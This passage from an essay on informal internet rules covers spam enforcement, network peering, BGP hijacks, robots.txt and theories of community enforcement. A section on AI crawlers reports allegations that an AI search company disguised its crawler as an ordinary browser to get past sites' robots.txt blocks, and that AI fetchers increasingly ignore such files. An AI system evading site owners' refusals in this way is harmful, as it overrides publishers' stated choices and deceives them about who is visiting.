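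Congress asked the FTC whether every unsolicited advertisement should carry a label, much as the council's members had labelled theirs. The FTC rejected the idea in *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) because it expected filters to block honest companies that used the label, while unlabelled messages from outlaws would still reach the inbox. When FTC staff sampled spam in April 2003, only 2% of messages carried a label, although labelling laws were in force in five states.

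The CAN-SPAM Act gave prosecutors and providers a clearer basis for suing, and by December 2005 they had brought more than 50 cases. The routine work of complying fell on law-abiding marketers. Investigators had trouble finding offenders, who hid behind infected computers, false registration details and chains of middlemen. Krebs on Security (2017), a cybersecurity news site, reported that the FTC was asking the public whether the Act was effective, 13 years after it took effect, and predicted that the agency would "get an earful".

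### The disconnection of McColo

Pursuing senders individually was slow, so some investigators looked for a chokepoint among the services spammers used, like the backbone sites of early Usenet. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, seemed to be one. Its customers included criminals who used its servers to control several of the largest botnets, and by one estimate the machines it hosted were responsible for 75% of the world's spam.

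Brian Krebs, then a Washington Post reporter, sent evidence about McColo to the companies that connected it to the internet, and they cut it off on 11 November 2008. The infected computers that sent the spam still worked, but they no longer received instructions. Organisations that tracked spam saw its volume fall that afternoon, in some cases by half. McColo's suppliers acted without an order from a court or regulator. They refused to do business with it, as Usenet volunteers had refused to carry posts from offending providers.

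The drop in spam after McColo's disconnection lasted about four months. McColo briefly regained a connection a few days later, long enough for the operators of one botnet to move their controls elsewhere. By the second half of March 2009, spam reaching Google's email filtering service had returned to its level before the shutdown. The network companies lost one customer, and the disconnection cut off any lawful business that McColo hosted along with the criminals. McColo supplied a large share of the market only because spammers had gathered there, and other hosts could replace it.

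### The banks behind the advertisements

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a service that was harder for spammers to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam, using data from seven outside sources and from infected machines they controlled in a laboratory. Their software visited the sites and picked out those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money.

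A spam sale depended on many companies, and the sellers could easily replace almost any of them except the bank. In one case, the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra on 27 October. The link used a domain name registered in Russia, a directory server in China and a web server in Brazil, and it led to a payment page hosted in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in one study, and ICIR, a Berkeley research centre whose staff took part, says that the Azerbaijani one processed more than 60% of the purchases. UC San Diego's *Spam study in the New York Times* (2011) noted that the newspaper's headline called credit cards a "choke point".

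Few banks wanted to process payments for sellers who advertised through spam, because the banks were liable if customers demanded refunds. Those that agreed typically held back 10% of a seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a seller who lost a web address could replace it within minutes for a few dollars, but one who lost a bank account might forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars and need weeks to find another.

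By then companies had begun to act on this weakness. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit of its product to identify the seller's bank, then complain to Visa or MasterCard. The card network told the bank to stop serving the seller or face fines. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, classing online pharmacies as high-risk and requiring banks that took on new high-risk sellers to have $100 million in capital.

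McCoy and colleagues spent two years following 40 affiliate programmes, which ran online shops and paid spammers a commission, typically 40% of each sale in the medicines trade. A focused campaign by software companies "decimated" credit-card sales of counterfeit software. Campaigns against pharmacies were less careful and did less damage, though some programmes closed and others completed fewer orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment. The researchers observed whatever campaigns took place, without a control group, and tracked sellers rather than the total volume of spam.

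The fading effect of a purely technical measure suggests why payments mattered. When ICIR researchers helped Twitter recognise fake accounts that dealers sold in bulk, 90% of the accounts they bought no longer worked on delivery. Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 50%. Google (2015) drew a similar lesson from its own efforts against fake accounts and listed the payment campaigns among the successes it wanted to build on.

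Brand owners paid for the test purchases, and banks bore the fines and extra checks. Visa also classed lawful online pharmacies as high-risk. The surviving sellers tried to protect their accounts with countermeasures. Payment pressure cannot stop spam that steals passwords or spreads harmful software without selling anything.

### Rules for sending to Gmail and Yahoo

Most personal email now goes through a few very large services, which gives them a chokepoint of their own, since a company that wants to reach consumers cannot avoid them. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced conditions for bulk senders, to take effect from February 2024. Google applied its strictest rules to anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Such senders had to:

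- prove that mail came from the domain it named, using three technical standards (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) that list a domain's authorised servers, sign its messages and check that the results match the visible sender
- let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and honour the request within two days
- keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%

Google first delayed some of the mail that broke the rules, then rejected a growing share of it. The rules resemble the promises of the 1997 council, which also included honest sender information and a way to opt out. But Google could check every message for compliance and did not need the sender's agreement.

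Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in May 2025, and Google tightened its enforcement that November. Google says Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This figure measures compliance with the authentication rule, not spam, because a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it. Spammers can also stay under 5,000 messages a day or take over a legitimate sender's account.

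These rules put the burden on the sender, whereas blocklists and filters left it with the recipient's provider. This is hardest on small organisations without technical staff, whose legitimate newsletters can fail the checks because of a configuration mistake. Forwarded mail can also fail them through no fault of the original sender.

By one estimate, spam made up 51.8% of all email sent in 2025. Kigerl cites figures of 45% for 2003 and 97% for 2009, but different companies produced them by different methods, so they show the trend only roughly. They also cover messages sent, most of which never reach an inbox.

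## Which informal internet rules survived the arrival of companies?

Advertisers broke Usenet's informal limits and most bulk mailers ignored the ones that applied to them, but two other informal rules lasted much longer after companies arrived. Network companies still make most of their connections with one another without a written contract, though this practice has not held up among some of the largest. For more than 20 years, the main search engines also mostly respected robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. That rule has come under strain since AI companies began collecting web pages.

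### Peering

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which reach each other in two main ways. A network can buy transit, paying a larger provider to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the internet. It can also peer with another network, where the two connect directly and exchange traffic meant for each other's customers, usually without charge.

When two internet providers rely on transit, both pay a third company to carry the data their customers exchange. Providers that exchange a lot of data can avoid this fee by peering, which means connecting their networks directly. They can run a cable between their machines in the same building or meet at an internet exchange point, a shared facility where many networks connect. But peering gives each provider a route only to the other and its customers, so most networks still buy some transit.

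Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports exchange points, has asked operators around the world how they make these agreements. The table compares the results of its *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Adhikari, 2011) and *2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Frigino, 2016).

| | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
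| Networks covered | 4,331 in 96 countries | 10,794 in 148 countries |
| Agreements | 142,210 | 1,935,822 |
| Agreements with a written contract | 698 (0.49%) | 1,347 (0.07%) |
| Agreements with the same terms for both sides | 99.73% | 99.98% |

Operators took part voluntarily, and Woodcock and Adhikari conceded that they had no independent record of all peering to check their sample against. The answers do seem reliable, because when both parties to an agreement replied, their answers matched in 99.52% of cases in 2011 and 98.71% in 2016.

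Operators can do without contracts because nearly all of them understand the terms the same way. Each side announces only the routes to its own customers, uses the standard routing protocol and takes reasonable care to help prevent abuse or crime. Some operators told the 2016 researchers that their old written contracts were expiring without being renewed, while the connections kept growing.

These figures are counts of agreements, regardless of how much traffic each one carries. Many of the agreements are made at exchange points where every member peers with every other. In 2011 the 144 members of one such arrangement in Hong Kong formed 10,296 pairs, equal to about 7% of all the agreements in the survey. When a subscriber to a network operators' mailing list asked how the survey had dealt with Netflix, which reportedly accounted for a third of internet traffic at the time, Bill Woodcock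 (2014) replied that it was a survey "of interconnection norms, not of hugeness". Netflix's link with the American provider Verizon would have counted as one agreement.

Networks often sign contracts for large links. Hannigan and Snijders (2017), in *Interconnection agreements at scale*, a guide for network operators, called it a myth that all interconnection rests on "a wink and a handshake". They thought handshake agreements worked well at exchange points, but most traffic flows over private links between two networks, and losing a big one is expensive. At their assumed price of $2 a month per megabit per second, replacing a link that carries 100 gigabits per second would cost $200,000 a month. Even so, a peering contract may be hard to enforce when neither side pays the other. One network manager told the researcher Uta Meier-Hahn that such contracts were "quasi unenforceable".

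The informal rule therefore governs most peering relationships but perhaps not most traffic. Its survival is still remarkable, because the parties are competing companies and peering has grown enormously since a few providers exchanged traffic at the Commercial Internet Exchange.

### How operators punish misconduct

Networks that peer have to trust one another to some extent, because each announces the addresses it can reach and the basic routing protocol does not check whether the announcement is true. A network that announces somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can attract traffic meant for them, which operators call a hijack.

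On 24 February 2008, a hijack made YouTube unreachable for much of the internet for about two hours. *The New Cartographers* (Mathew and Cheshire, 2012) explains that Pakistan's government had ordered the blocking of one video. The Pakistan Internet Exchange carried out the order by announcing a false route to YouTube that led nowhere. The announcement should have stayed inside Pakistan, but it spread through PCCW, the Hong Kong company that provided the exchange's international connection. PCCW disconnected the exchange until the rest of the internet had recovered.

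Deliberate hijackers can last longer. APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018), by the internet analyst Doug Madory, describes Bitcanal, a Portuguese company that had hijacked addresses for years. In 2014 it took addresses belonging to the attorney general of Texas. Hijacked addresses are useful for sending spam because blocklists may not include them yet.

On 25 June 2018 the security researcher Ronald Guilmette described Bitcanal's latest hijacks on a network operators' mailing list and asked why its transit providers still carried them. Two of the providers, GTT and Cogent, disconnected Bitcanal at once. Bitcanal then connected through the Belgian company BICS, which dropped it after learning of its reputation. Exchange points in London and Amsterdam also expelled it. When its Portuguese provider cut it off on 10 July, it had almost no connection left.

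Canter and Siegel had also moved from provider to provider after their Usenet advertisement, but they always found another that would keep them for a while. Bitcanal's new providers dropped it within days because operators were telling one another about it. But this coordination came late, as a large German exchange point had reportedly expelled Bitcanal the year before. Madory wondered whether others would have acted sooner if they had known. A network closely linked to Bitcanal also lost its connection but soon returned through another provider.

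Field research suggests that network operators usually behave because they know one another and remember who caused trouble. For *Creating connectivity*, Meier-Hahn (2015) interviewed 50 engineers, peering negotiators and exchange staff and analysed 38 of the interviews. Only two of those 38 people denied that trust played any role. She estimated that at most 10,000 of the internet's 50,000 or more networks actively managed their own connections, and compared the people who managed them to a small town, as Hardy did with early ARPANET. They meet at conferences and keep in touch through chat channels. *The Intimate Spaces of Network Interconnection Markets*, based on fieldwork in North America, likewise found that norms of trust and openness depended on negotiators meeting in person.

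Operators also need one another, because an internet provider that cannot reach other networks has nothing to sell. As one interviewee put it, if competitors refuse to cooperate, "none of them have a product". Self-interest also discourages some kinds of cheating without any punishment. A network earns money by carrying its customers' traffic, so if it announced routes to other networks, it would carry strangers' traffic for free.

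The engineer who made that point was less sure about sanctions. He said that in theory "the wires get cut" when someone breaks the rules, but that practice was "not quite so obvious". Bitcanal stayed in business for a long time, which supports his doubt. Many operators therefore also filter the routes they accept and monitor their peers.

De-peering, or ending a peering connection, is the main sanction available to the injured network. Meier-Hahn reports in *The Secrets of De-Peering* that operators widely accept it as a response to attacks, false routes or a peer's failure to provide promised capacity. One operator told her, "Someone spamming my network is a damn good reason to de-peer." De-peering is rare, and operators often reconnect once the peer has fixed the problem.

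### When one side is much larger

Operators disagree more about de-peering for money. One of Meier-Hahn's interviewees explained that in a true peering relationship, neither side would ask the other to reconnect if someone cut the cable. If one of them does ask, it has shown that it needs the link more and can expect to become a paying customer.

A very large network can put this pressure on another more quietly by declining to add capacity as traffic grows and waiting for the link to become so slow that the other side agrees to pay. Disconnecting the other network would leave customers on both sides unable to reach each other and cause a public row. One interviewee said it was better "to appear incompetent" than to be seen demanding money.

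Meta and Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecoms company, went to court over whether Meta had to pay for its direct connection to Telekom's network. *What is a fair share of cost between network operators*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says that Meta's subsidiary Edge Network Services had paid for 24 private links at seven sites. When the contract ended, Edge kept sending data through them and maintained that the two companies were now peering for free. Telekom said Edge still had to pay. In 2024 a court in Cologne awarded Telekom more than €20 million. Meta ended the direct connection that September, and in *Why We're Having to End Our Direct Peering Relationship With Deutsche Telekom* (2024) it accused Telekom of endangering the open internet.

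On 10 February 2026 the appeal court in Düsseldorf raised the sum to more than €30 million. It held that Edge had accepted Telekom's offer by continuing to use the links, even though Edge had said it did not want a paid contract. Edge could have sent its data through a third company, as it later did. According to *Meta subsidiary loses appeal against Deutsche Telekom over network services* (2026), the court did not allow a further appeal, though Edge could challenge that refusal in the federal court.

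The ruling applied ordinary German contract law to one dispute over links that had once been paid for. It still matters for handshake agreements because the 2016 survey described written contracts expiring while the connections continued. At least in Germany, a company that lets a paid contract lapse this way can't assume the link has become free.

Other large providers are moving away from free exchange. Vodafone announced on 6 November 2025 that it would leave Germany's public exchange points and planned to do the same in other countries in 2026, according to PPC Land's *Vodafone withdraws from public internet exchanges in Germany* (2025). Networks that want to peer with it must now go through a Berlin company, Inter.link, and pay by data volume. heise online's *Vodafone leaves public internet exchange points* (2025) adds that Vodafone is keeping its direct links with large streaming and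 cloud companies. Few of its customers would notice a slower connection to a small hosting company, but they would complain if YouTube stopped working.

### Robots.txt

A crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages, usually by following links from one page to the next. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran an early web directory, proposed a way for website owners to control crawlers, some of which were overloading servers. The owner puts a plain text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before fetching anything else. A short one might look like this:

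```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two lines are a request for GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect text for training its models, to stay off the whole site. The asterisk stands for all other crawlers, which may fetch everything except the "drafts" folder.

A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. The 1994 document describing the convention said that nobody enforced it and that not every crawler would follow it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, did not turn the convention into a formal specification until 2022. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes how that specification works and where it fails.

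Search engines mostly obeyed robots.txt because both they and the websites benefited. Search engines needed pages to list, and most sites wanted the visitors they sent. The file also helped crawlers avoid useless pages. A search engine with a bad reputation could lose access, because site administrators could find its crawler's name in their server logs and block it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises an early study of more than 7,500 sites, which found that owners were more likely to admit the crawlers of well-known search engines such as Google and Yahoo.

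Crawler operators also faced some legal pressure. In 2000 a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site that had evaded eBay's blocks, to stop crawling eBay. The court relied on trespass to chattels, the old property rule that CompuServe had used against a bulk mailer three years earlier. Without such a lawsuit, a crawler's owner risked losing little besides access and reputation.

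Compliance with robots.txt was never complete. In 2017 the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, said it would pay less attention to the files because site owners wrote them for search engines. For example, a new owner of an expired web address could use the file to hide the archive's copies of the previous owner's pages.

### What happened when AI companies came for the text

AI companies use automated visitors for several purposes. OpenAI gives each a separate name:

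- GPTBot collects pages for training models.
- OAI-SearchBot builds an index for ChatGPT's search results.
- ChatGPT-User fetches a page when somebody's question to ChatGPT requires it.

Training breaks the old exchange of pages for visitors most clearly, because a model can use what it learned from a page without sending anyone to it. Chatbots that search the web or fetch pages may send some visitors, but people who get their answer in the chat have less reason to click. Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of about a fifth of all websites and sells tools for blocking crawlers, compared how many pages companies' crawlers fetched with how many visitors their services sent back. In June 2025 Google fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the gap, because visits from mobile apps often carry no record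 of where they came from.

Website owners responded by closing their sites to AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and sites known for misinformation. The share of reputable sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. If crawlers obey these files, AI systems will have easier access to the worse sources. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026, found that nearly 40% of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Cloudflare's.

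The best experiment on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). The researchers changed the file on their own institution's websites and used 40 days of server records to see how 130 self-identified bots reacted. The instructions ranged from a request to wait between visits to a ban on the whole site. Under the ban, a fully compliant bot would fetch only robots.txt, so the researchers measured compliance as the share of each bot's requests that went to that file.

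Bots complied less as the instructions became stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine marketing obeyed most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. This surprised the researchers, because press reports had accused AI bots of ignoring robots.txt. Compliance varied widely between individual bots, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. A bot that makes few requests may comply with an instruction to slow down without having read it. The study covers only one institution, and the researchers could not attribute the behaviour of bots that hid their identity.

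Earlier studies had similarly mixed results. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites one that found the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, and another that found moderate compliance and attributed some violations to spoofing, in which one program uses another's name. The name "GPTBot" in a server's records therefore doesn't prove that the visitor came from OpenAI.

Commercial traffic data suggest that compliance with robots.txt has worsened. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that 3.3% of AI bot requests ignored the file in late 2024 and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Rijo reports a figure of 15% of AI fetchers for Europe in 2026. TollBit earns money when publishers decide that robots.txt is not enough, and it sees only its own customers' sites. The figures also don't separate deliberate violations from visits that a company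 believes the file doesn't cover.

### The argument over fetching for users

The dispute over that view became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and banned all bots from them, yet Perplexity could answer detailed questions about their contents. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity switched to an undeclared one that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and made 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of another company's browser service, and that fetching a page at a user's request was different from crawling.

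In the same test, ChatGPT-User read the robots.txt file and stopped. OpenAI has since moved closer to Perplexity's argument. Its documentation now says that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*). New data in August 2026 showed the bot reaching sites that had disallowed it.

OpenAI's position has some basis in the original rule. Koster's 1994 document described robots as programs that move through many pages by following links, and nobody expects a web browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. A person who asks ChatGPT to summarize a link is doing something much like browsing.

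But a reader with a browser sees the publisher's advertisements and may subscribe, while a chatbot's user may never see the site. To answer one question, an assistant can also fetch many pages that the user would not have opened. If assistants replace a large share of ordinary browsing, an exemption for user requests would leave site owners with little control over the use that matters most to their income. The old convention doesn't settle whether to exempt these requests, because it dates from a time when people and automated visitors were easy to tell apart.

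### Blocking, charging and suing

Many publishers have stopped relying on the file. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on newly registered customer sites unless the owner chose to admit them. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported that Reuters and Time were blocking all AI bots except those on an approved list. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reported that the Journal began disallowing bots by default in November and noted that bot traffic was beginning to rival traffic from human readers.

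Smaller outlets are doing it too. Bay City News, a non-profit news service in the San Francisco area, found that AI bots were ignoring its robots.txt file. *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how the service blocked them. With robots.txt, an owner had to name each unwelcome crawler or ban all of them. An approved list instead names the crawlers that are welcome, so it keeps out new ones the owner has never heard of.

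Publishers must still weigh protection against visibility, as FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* observed of large publishers, because a site that AI services cannot read may not appear in their answers. Cloudflare and TollBit offer paid access as a compromise. In Cloudflare's system, which it began testing in July 2025, the exchange has four steps:

1. The site owner sets a price for each request.
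2. When an AI crawler asks for a page, Cloudflare's server replies with the web's standard "payment required" code and the price.
3. The crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the owner.

This works only if the crawler identifies itself and its operator prefers paying to evading the block.

Courts have given robots.txt limited support. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had ignored the file and so broken a US law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 on other grounds, including breach of contract and trespass to chattels. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited its site more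 than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Anthropic disputed the claims.

In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on ways for site owners to state how AI companies may use their pages, since robots.txt covers only whether a crawler may fetch them. Engineers are also working on a system in which a crawler signs its requests cryptographically, so that a site can verify who operates the crawler. Usenet volunteers solved a similar problem of forged identity by signing the lists they used against spam.

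In November 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a proposed robots.txt signal for refusing AI training. Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that each company gave a different timetable and that publishers would still depend on the companies to honour the signal. The signal concerns training, so it does not settle the argument about user requests, and it does not bind developers outside the group.

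### How the cases differ

The table compares these conventions with Usenet's restraint on advertising in 1994.

| | Peering | Search engines and robots.txt | AI crawlers and robots.txt | Advertising on Usenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many parties can break the rule? | At most about 10,000 actively managed networks | Fewer than a dozen search engines that mattered to most sites | Hundreds of bots, some anonymous | Anyone with an account |
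| Can others identify them? | Yes, by registered network number | Usually | The main ones, but others can use their names | Usually, but they could open new accounts |
| Do the parties need each other? | Yes, unless one is dominant | Yes, sites supplied pages and got visitors | Developers need pages, but sites get few visitors back | Advertisers needed readers, who did not need them |
| Can the injured party refuse service? | Yes, by disconnecting | Yes, by blocking the crawler | Only when it can recognise the crawler | Only on its own server |

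Peering does well on the last three points, though it weakens where a large company doesn't need a smaller one. Thousands of networks take part, so small numbers can't explain why it survived. It matters more that networks can recognise each other by name and withdraw their connections.

Robots.txt weakened even though a newspaper in 2026 has much better tools for blocking crawlers than a website owner had in 1996. The newspaper now benefits less from a crawler's visits, and disguising a crawler has become more profitable. Small sites depend on firms such as Cloudflare to recognise crawlers. Those firms can now block an AI developer from millions of sites at once, which no Usenet administrator could do to an advertiser.

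Site owners find it hardest to refuse a company when it also offers something they cannot do without. In 2025, Google used pages collected by its search crawler to write the AI summaries above its search results. Owners could keep their sites out of the training of Google's separate AI models with a line in robots.txt, but if they blocked the search crawler to stay out of the summaries, they would also have lost their ordinary search visitors.

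## Which explanation of the collapse fits the evidence?

Restraint on Usenet broke down mainly because a lost account had become easy to replace. In the 1980s most users got their connection from a university or an employer and could not easily get another. By 1994 anyone could buy one for $30. Profit, the growth of the network, the end of official rules and the low cost of sending messages mattered too, but each was also present in some case where informal pressure worked.

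### Why people keep unwritten rules

*Of Coase & Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) found that ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, mostly ignored the law when settling disputes over stray cattle. In some districts the law made owners pay for damage their animals did, and in others it usually did not. Residents of both followed the same unwritten rule that owners are responsible for their animals. A farmer who found a neighbour's cow in his field phoned the neighbour, put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. If a neighbour's debts grew too large, people gossiped, then threatened to harm the animals. Only a few went to county officials, and hardly any went to court.

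Ellickson's explanation was that neighbours dealt with one another over water, fences, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department, and expected to keep doing so for years. He later called such groups close-knit, meaning that power is spread widely among the members and they can easily learn how others have behaved.

The system had no effect on a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis moved to the county in about 1973, and by 1981 his cowboys were running two to three thousand cattle across other people's land. He didn't care what his neighbours thought, so they complained to the county cattlemen's association, hoping he would care what other big ranchers thought, but he didn't. The association's president explained that informal pressure would not work on Ellis because he "hasn't been in [the County] all that long". Ellis finally built three miles of fence after a county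 politician threatened to support stricter law for the area. A few months later his banks seized the cattle, and he left the county, ordering his men to destroy the fence.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, compared communities that had looked after shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations with others that had failed, and listed the conditions the successful ones met. The sociologists Kollock and Smith (1994) applied her list to Usenet in *Managing the Virtual Commons*. Their draft is dated 31 January 1994, ten weeks before Canter and Siegel's advertisement.

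| Ostrom's condition | Usenet in early 1994, according to Kollock and Smith |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the group | Almost every newsgroup was open to anyone |
| Rules that suit local needs | Some newsgroups had written guides, but many had no agreed rules |
| Members can change the rules | Members wrote the rules themselves |
| Outside authorities leave the group alone | Governments interfered little |
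| Members watch one another | Very easy, because everyone saw every post and usually the sender's address |
| Punishments that start small and grow | Insults were easy, but loss of an account was rare and people could get round it |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | None, so quarrels lasted until people tired of them |

Usenet was good at making rules and spotting offenders, but bad at keeping people out and punishing offenders. Kollock and Smith concluded that computer networks made monitoring easier and sanctions harder. They also noted that many people follow a rule only if they believe most others do.

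A lack of communication does not explain the collapse. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) reports laboratory experiments in which people took less from a shared resource when they could simply talk to one another. Usenet users could already do so, and had discussed advertising for more than a decade.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that people who keep changing partners can still cooperate if cheating one person brings punishment from the rest. This works best when everyone carries a label that changes with their conduct, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. A university email address was such a label, since strangers could see from it whom to complain to.

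Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, split the problem into detecting cheats and punishing them. Punishment is difficult because everyone benefits from it, but the person who does it bears the burden. News of cheating also travels less well as a group grows. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the medieval Mediterranean, kept their agents honest by writing letters to one another about misconduct. They would use only other Maghribis as agents, and these were hard to find in new markets.

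In an earlier model, *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) found that people stay honest everywhere without outside enforcement only if the world is small enough, that paying an outside enforcer is worthwhile only in a large world, and that middle-sized worlds do worst.

The diamond trade avoids this problem with two levels of enforcement. Each of about twenty exchanges watches its own members, and if a member refuses to pay an arbitration award, every exchange posts his name and photograph. Usenet had a similar system as long as each university or company watched its own users.

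### A simple condition

The common idea in these theories fits in one line. A member who cares only about gains and losses obeys a rule when

G < p × V

- G is the one-time gain from breaking the rule.
- p is the chance that others will both catch the rule-breaker and exclude them.
- V is the value today of everything the member would lose through exclusion. If the member can replace what they lose, V is only the cost of replacing it.

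The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration.

| | Firm that depends on the network | Sender with a throwaway account |
|---|---|---|
| G, gain from one mass advertisement | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| p, chance of exclusion | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| V, loss from exclusion | $2,000,000 | $50 |
| p × V | $1,000,000 | $47.50 |
| Decision | Obey | Break the rule |

The firm has ten times as much to gain as the sender and a much better chance of getting away with it, yet it obeys. It would still obey if the chance of exclusion fell to 3%, because its expected loss would be $60,000 (3% of $2 million), which is more than it would gain. Better detection would not deter the sender, who would lose only $50 even if exclusion were certain.

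One remedy is to make accounts expensive to replace. At a 95% chance of exclusion, this sender would have to lose about $5,300 each time it was excluded to be deterred, but a deposit of that size would shut out nearly every ordinary user. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) makes the general point that a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor. It proposes instead that an intermediary give each person one permanent pseudonym, without knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom.

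The condition also helps with a question nobody can settle, which is how much Canter and Siegel earned. They claimed $100,000. Even a hundredth of that would have paid for their $30-a-month account for nearly three years. The harassment also hurt them, but the notoriety made up for some of it.

This calculation doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. Some people obey a rule because they think it is right, which is probably why so few Usenet users forged messages when forging was easy. Others misjudge how people will react or don't think about it. DEC's marketing manager and Clarence Thomas, who posted the religious message of January 1994, both broke the rules before anyone had punished them. At DEC, the punishment prevented a second offence.

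### Did profit make companies immune to shame?

DEC is the clearest counterexample to the profit explanation. Its marketing manager credited the 1978 message with millions of dollars in sales, yet the company stopped after one warning. UUNET, CompuServe and Netcom were also in business to make money, and in 1997 and 1998 each gave in to Usenet volunteers within days. Thomas had nothing to sell and still posted to more than a thousand newsgroups.

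Shame may be the wrong word for what motivated these companies. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* (Posner and Rasmusen, 1999) distinguishes shame from guilt, from the damage done when others learn something bad about a person, and from punishments that burden whoever inflicts them. DEC risked losing access to a network that many of its customers used, and UUNET risked losing customers. Because both companies had these practical reasons to respond, it hardly matters whether anyone there felt embarrassed.

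DEC needed the good opinion of the people complaining, because it sold computers to people like them. The lawyers Canter and Siegel needed about a thousand clients, by their own count, out of a network of millions, so they could offend everyone else and still have enough clients. The publicity that a crowd normally uses to shame someone brought them business.

Profit does matter through the size of G. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2023) models a large population in which people sometimes misread one another's conduct. As the gain from cheating rises, cooperation falls faster in this population than between two fixed partners. Community pressure therefore works best against small temptations. It could deter off-topic jokes more easily than an advertisement that might bring in thousands of dollars.

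### Did the network become too big and too anonymous?

Anonymity cannot explain the events of April 1994, because the lawyers put their own names on the advertisement so that clients could write to them. The religious message was just as easy to trace. Anonymity mattered later, when spammers posted through strangers' badly configured computers and bought accounts with false details.

The usual argument about size, that an offender in a large group can hope to go unnoticed, also works less well on Usenet than elsewhere. As Kollock and Smith pointed out, every reader of a newsgroup sees the offending post, so a bigger group means more witnesses and more angry people.

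Growth caused trouble in a different way, by making it more likely that someone would advertise despite the reaction. One such person was enough, because a single account could reach the whole network. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one user in 100,000 is willing to post an advertisement everywhere and ignore the reaction. Among 10,000 users, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such person. Kollock and Smith estimate that two million people used Usenet in early 1994, and at that size there would be about twenty.

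Growth also weakened the ties that made people care about their standing. Dixit notes that eBay, which relied on buyers and sellers rating each other, had to add more formal controls as it grew. By 1994 Usenet may have been what he calls a middle-sized world, too big for everyone to care about their reputation but without the filters and coordinated penalties that came later.

Cheap new identities help to explain why newcomers were such a problem. In Friedman and Resnick's model, strangers meet in pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. When nobody can change their name, everyone cooperates and the average is close to 1. When new names are free, a cheat can come back as an innocent newcomer, so established players protect themselves by treating all newcomers badly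 at first. The newcomers "pay their dues", and the average falls to

1 − α / (2 − α)

where α is the share of players who leave and are replaced in each round. If a tenth leave each round, the average is about 0.95. If a fifth leave, it is about 0.89. Friedman and Resnick proved that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better.

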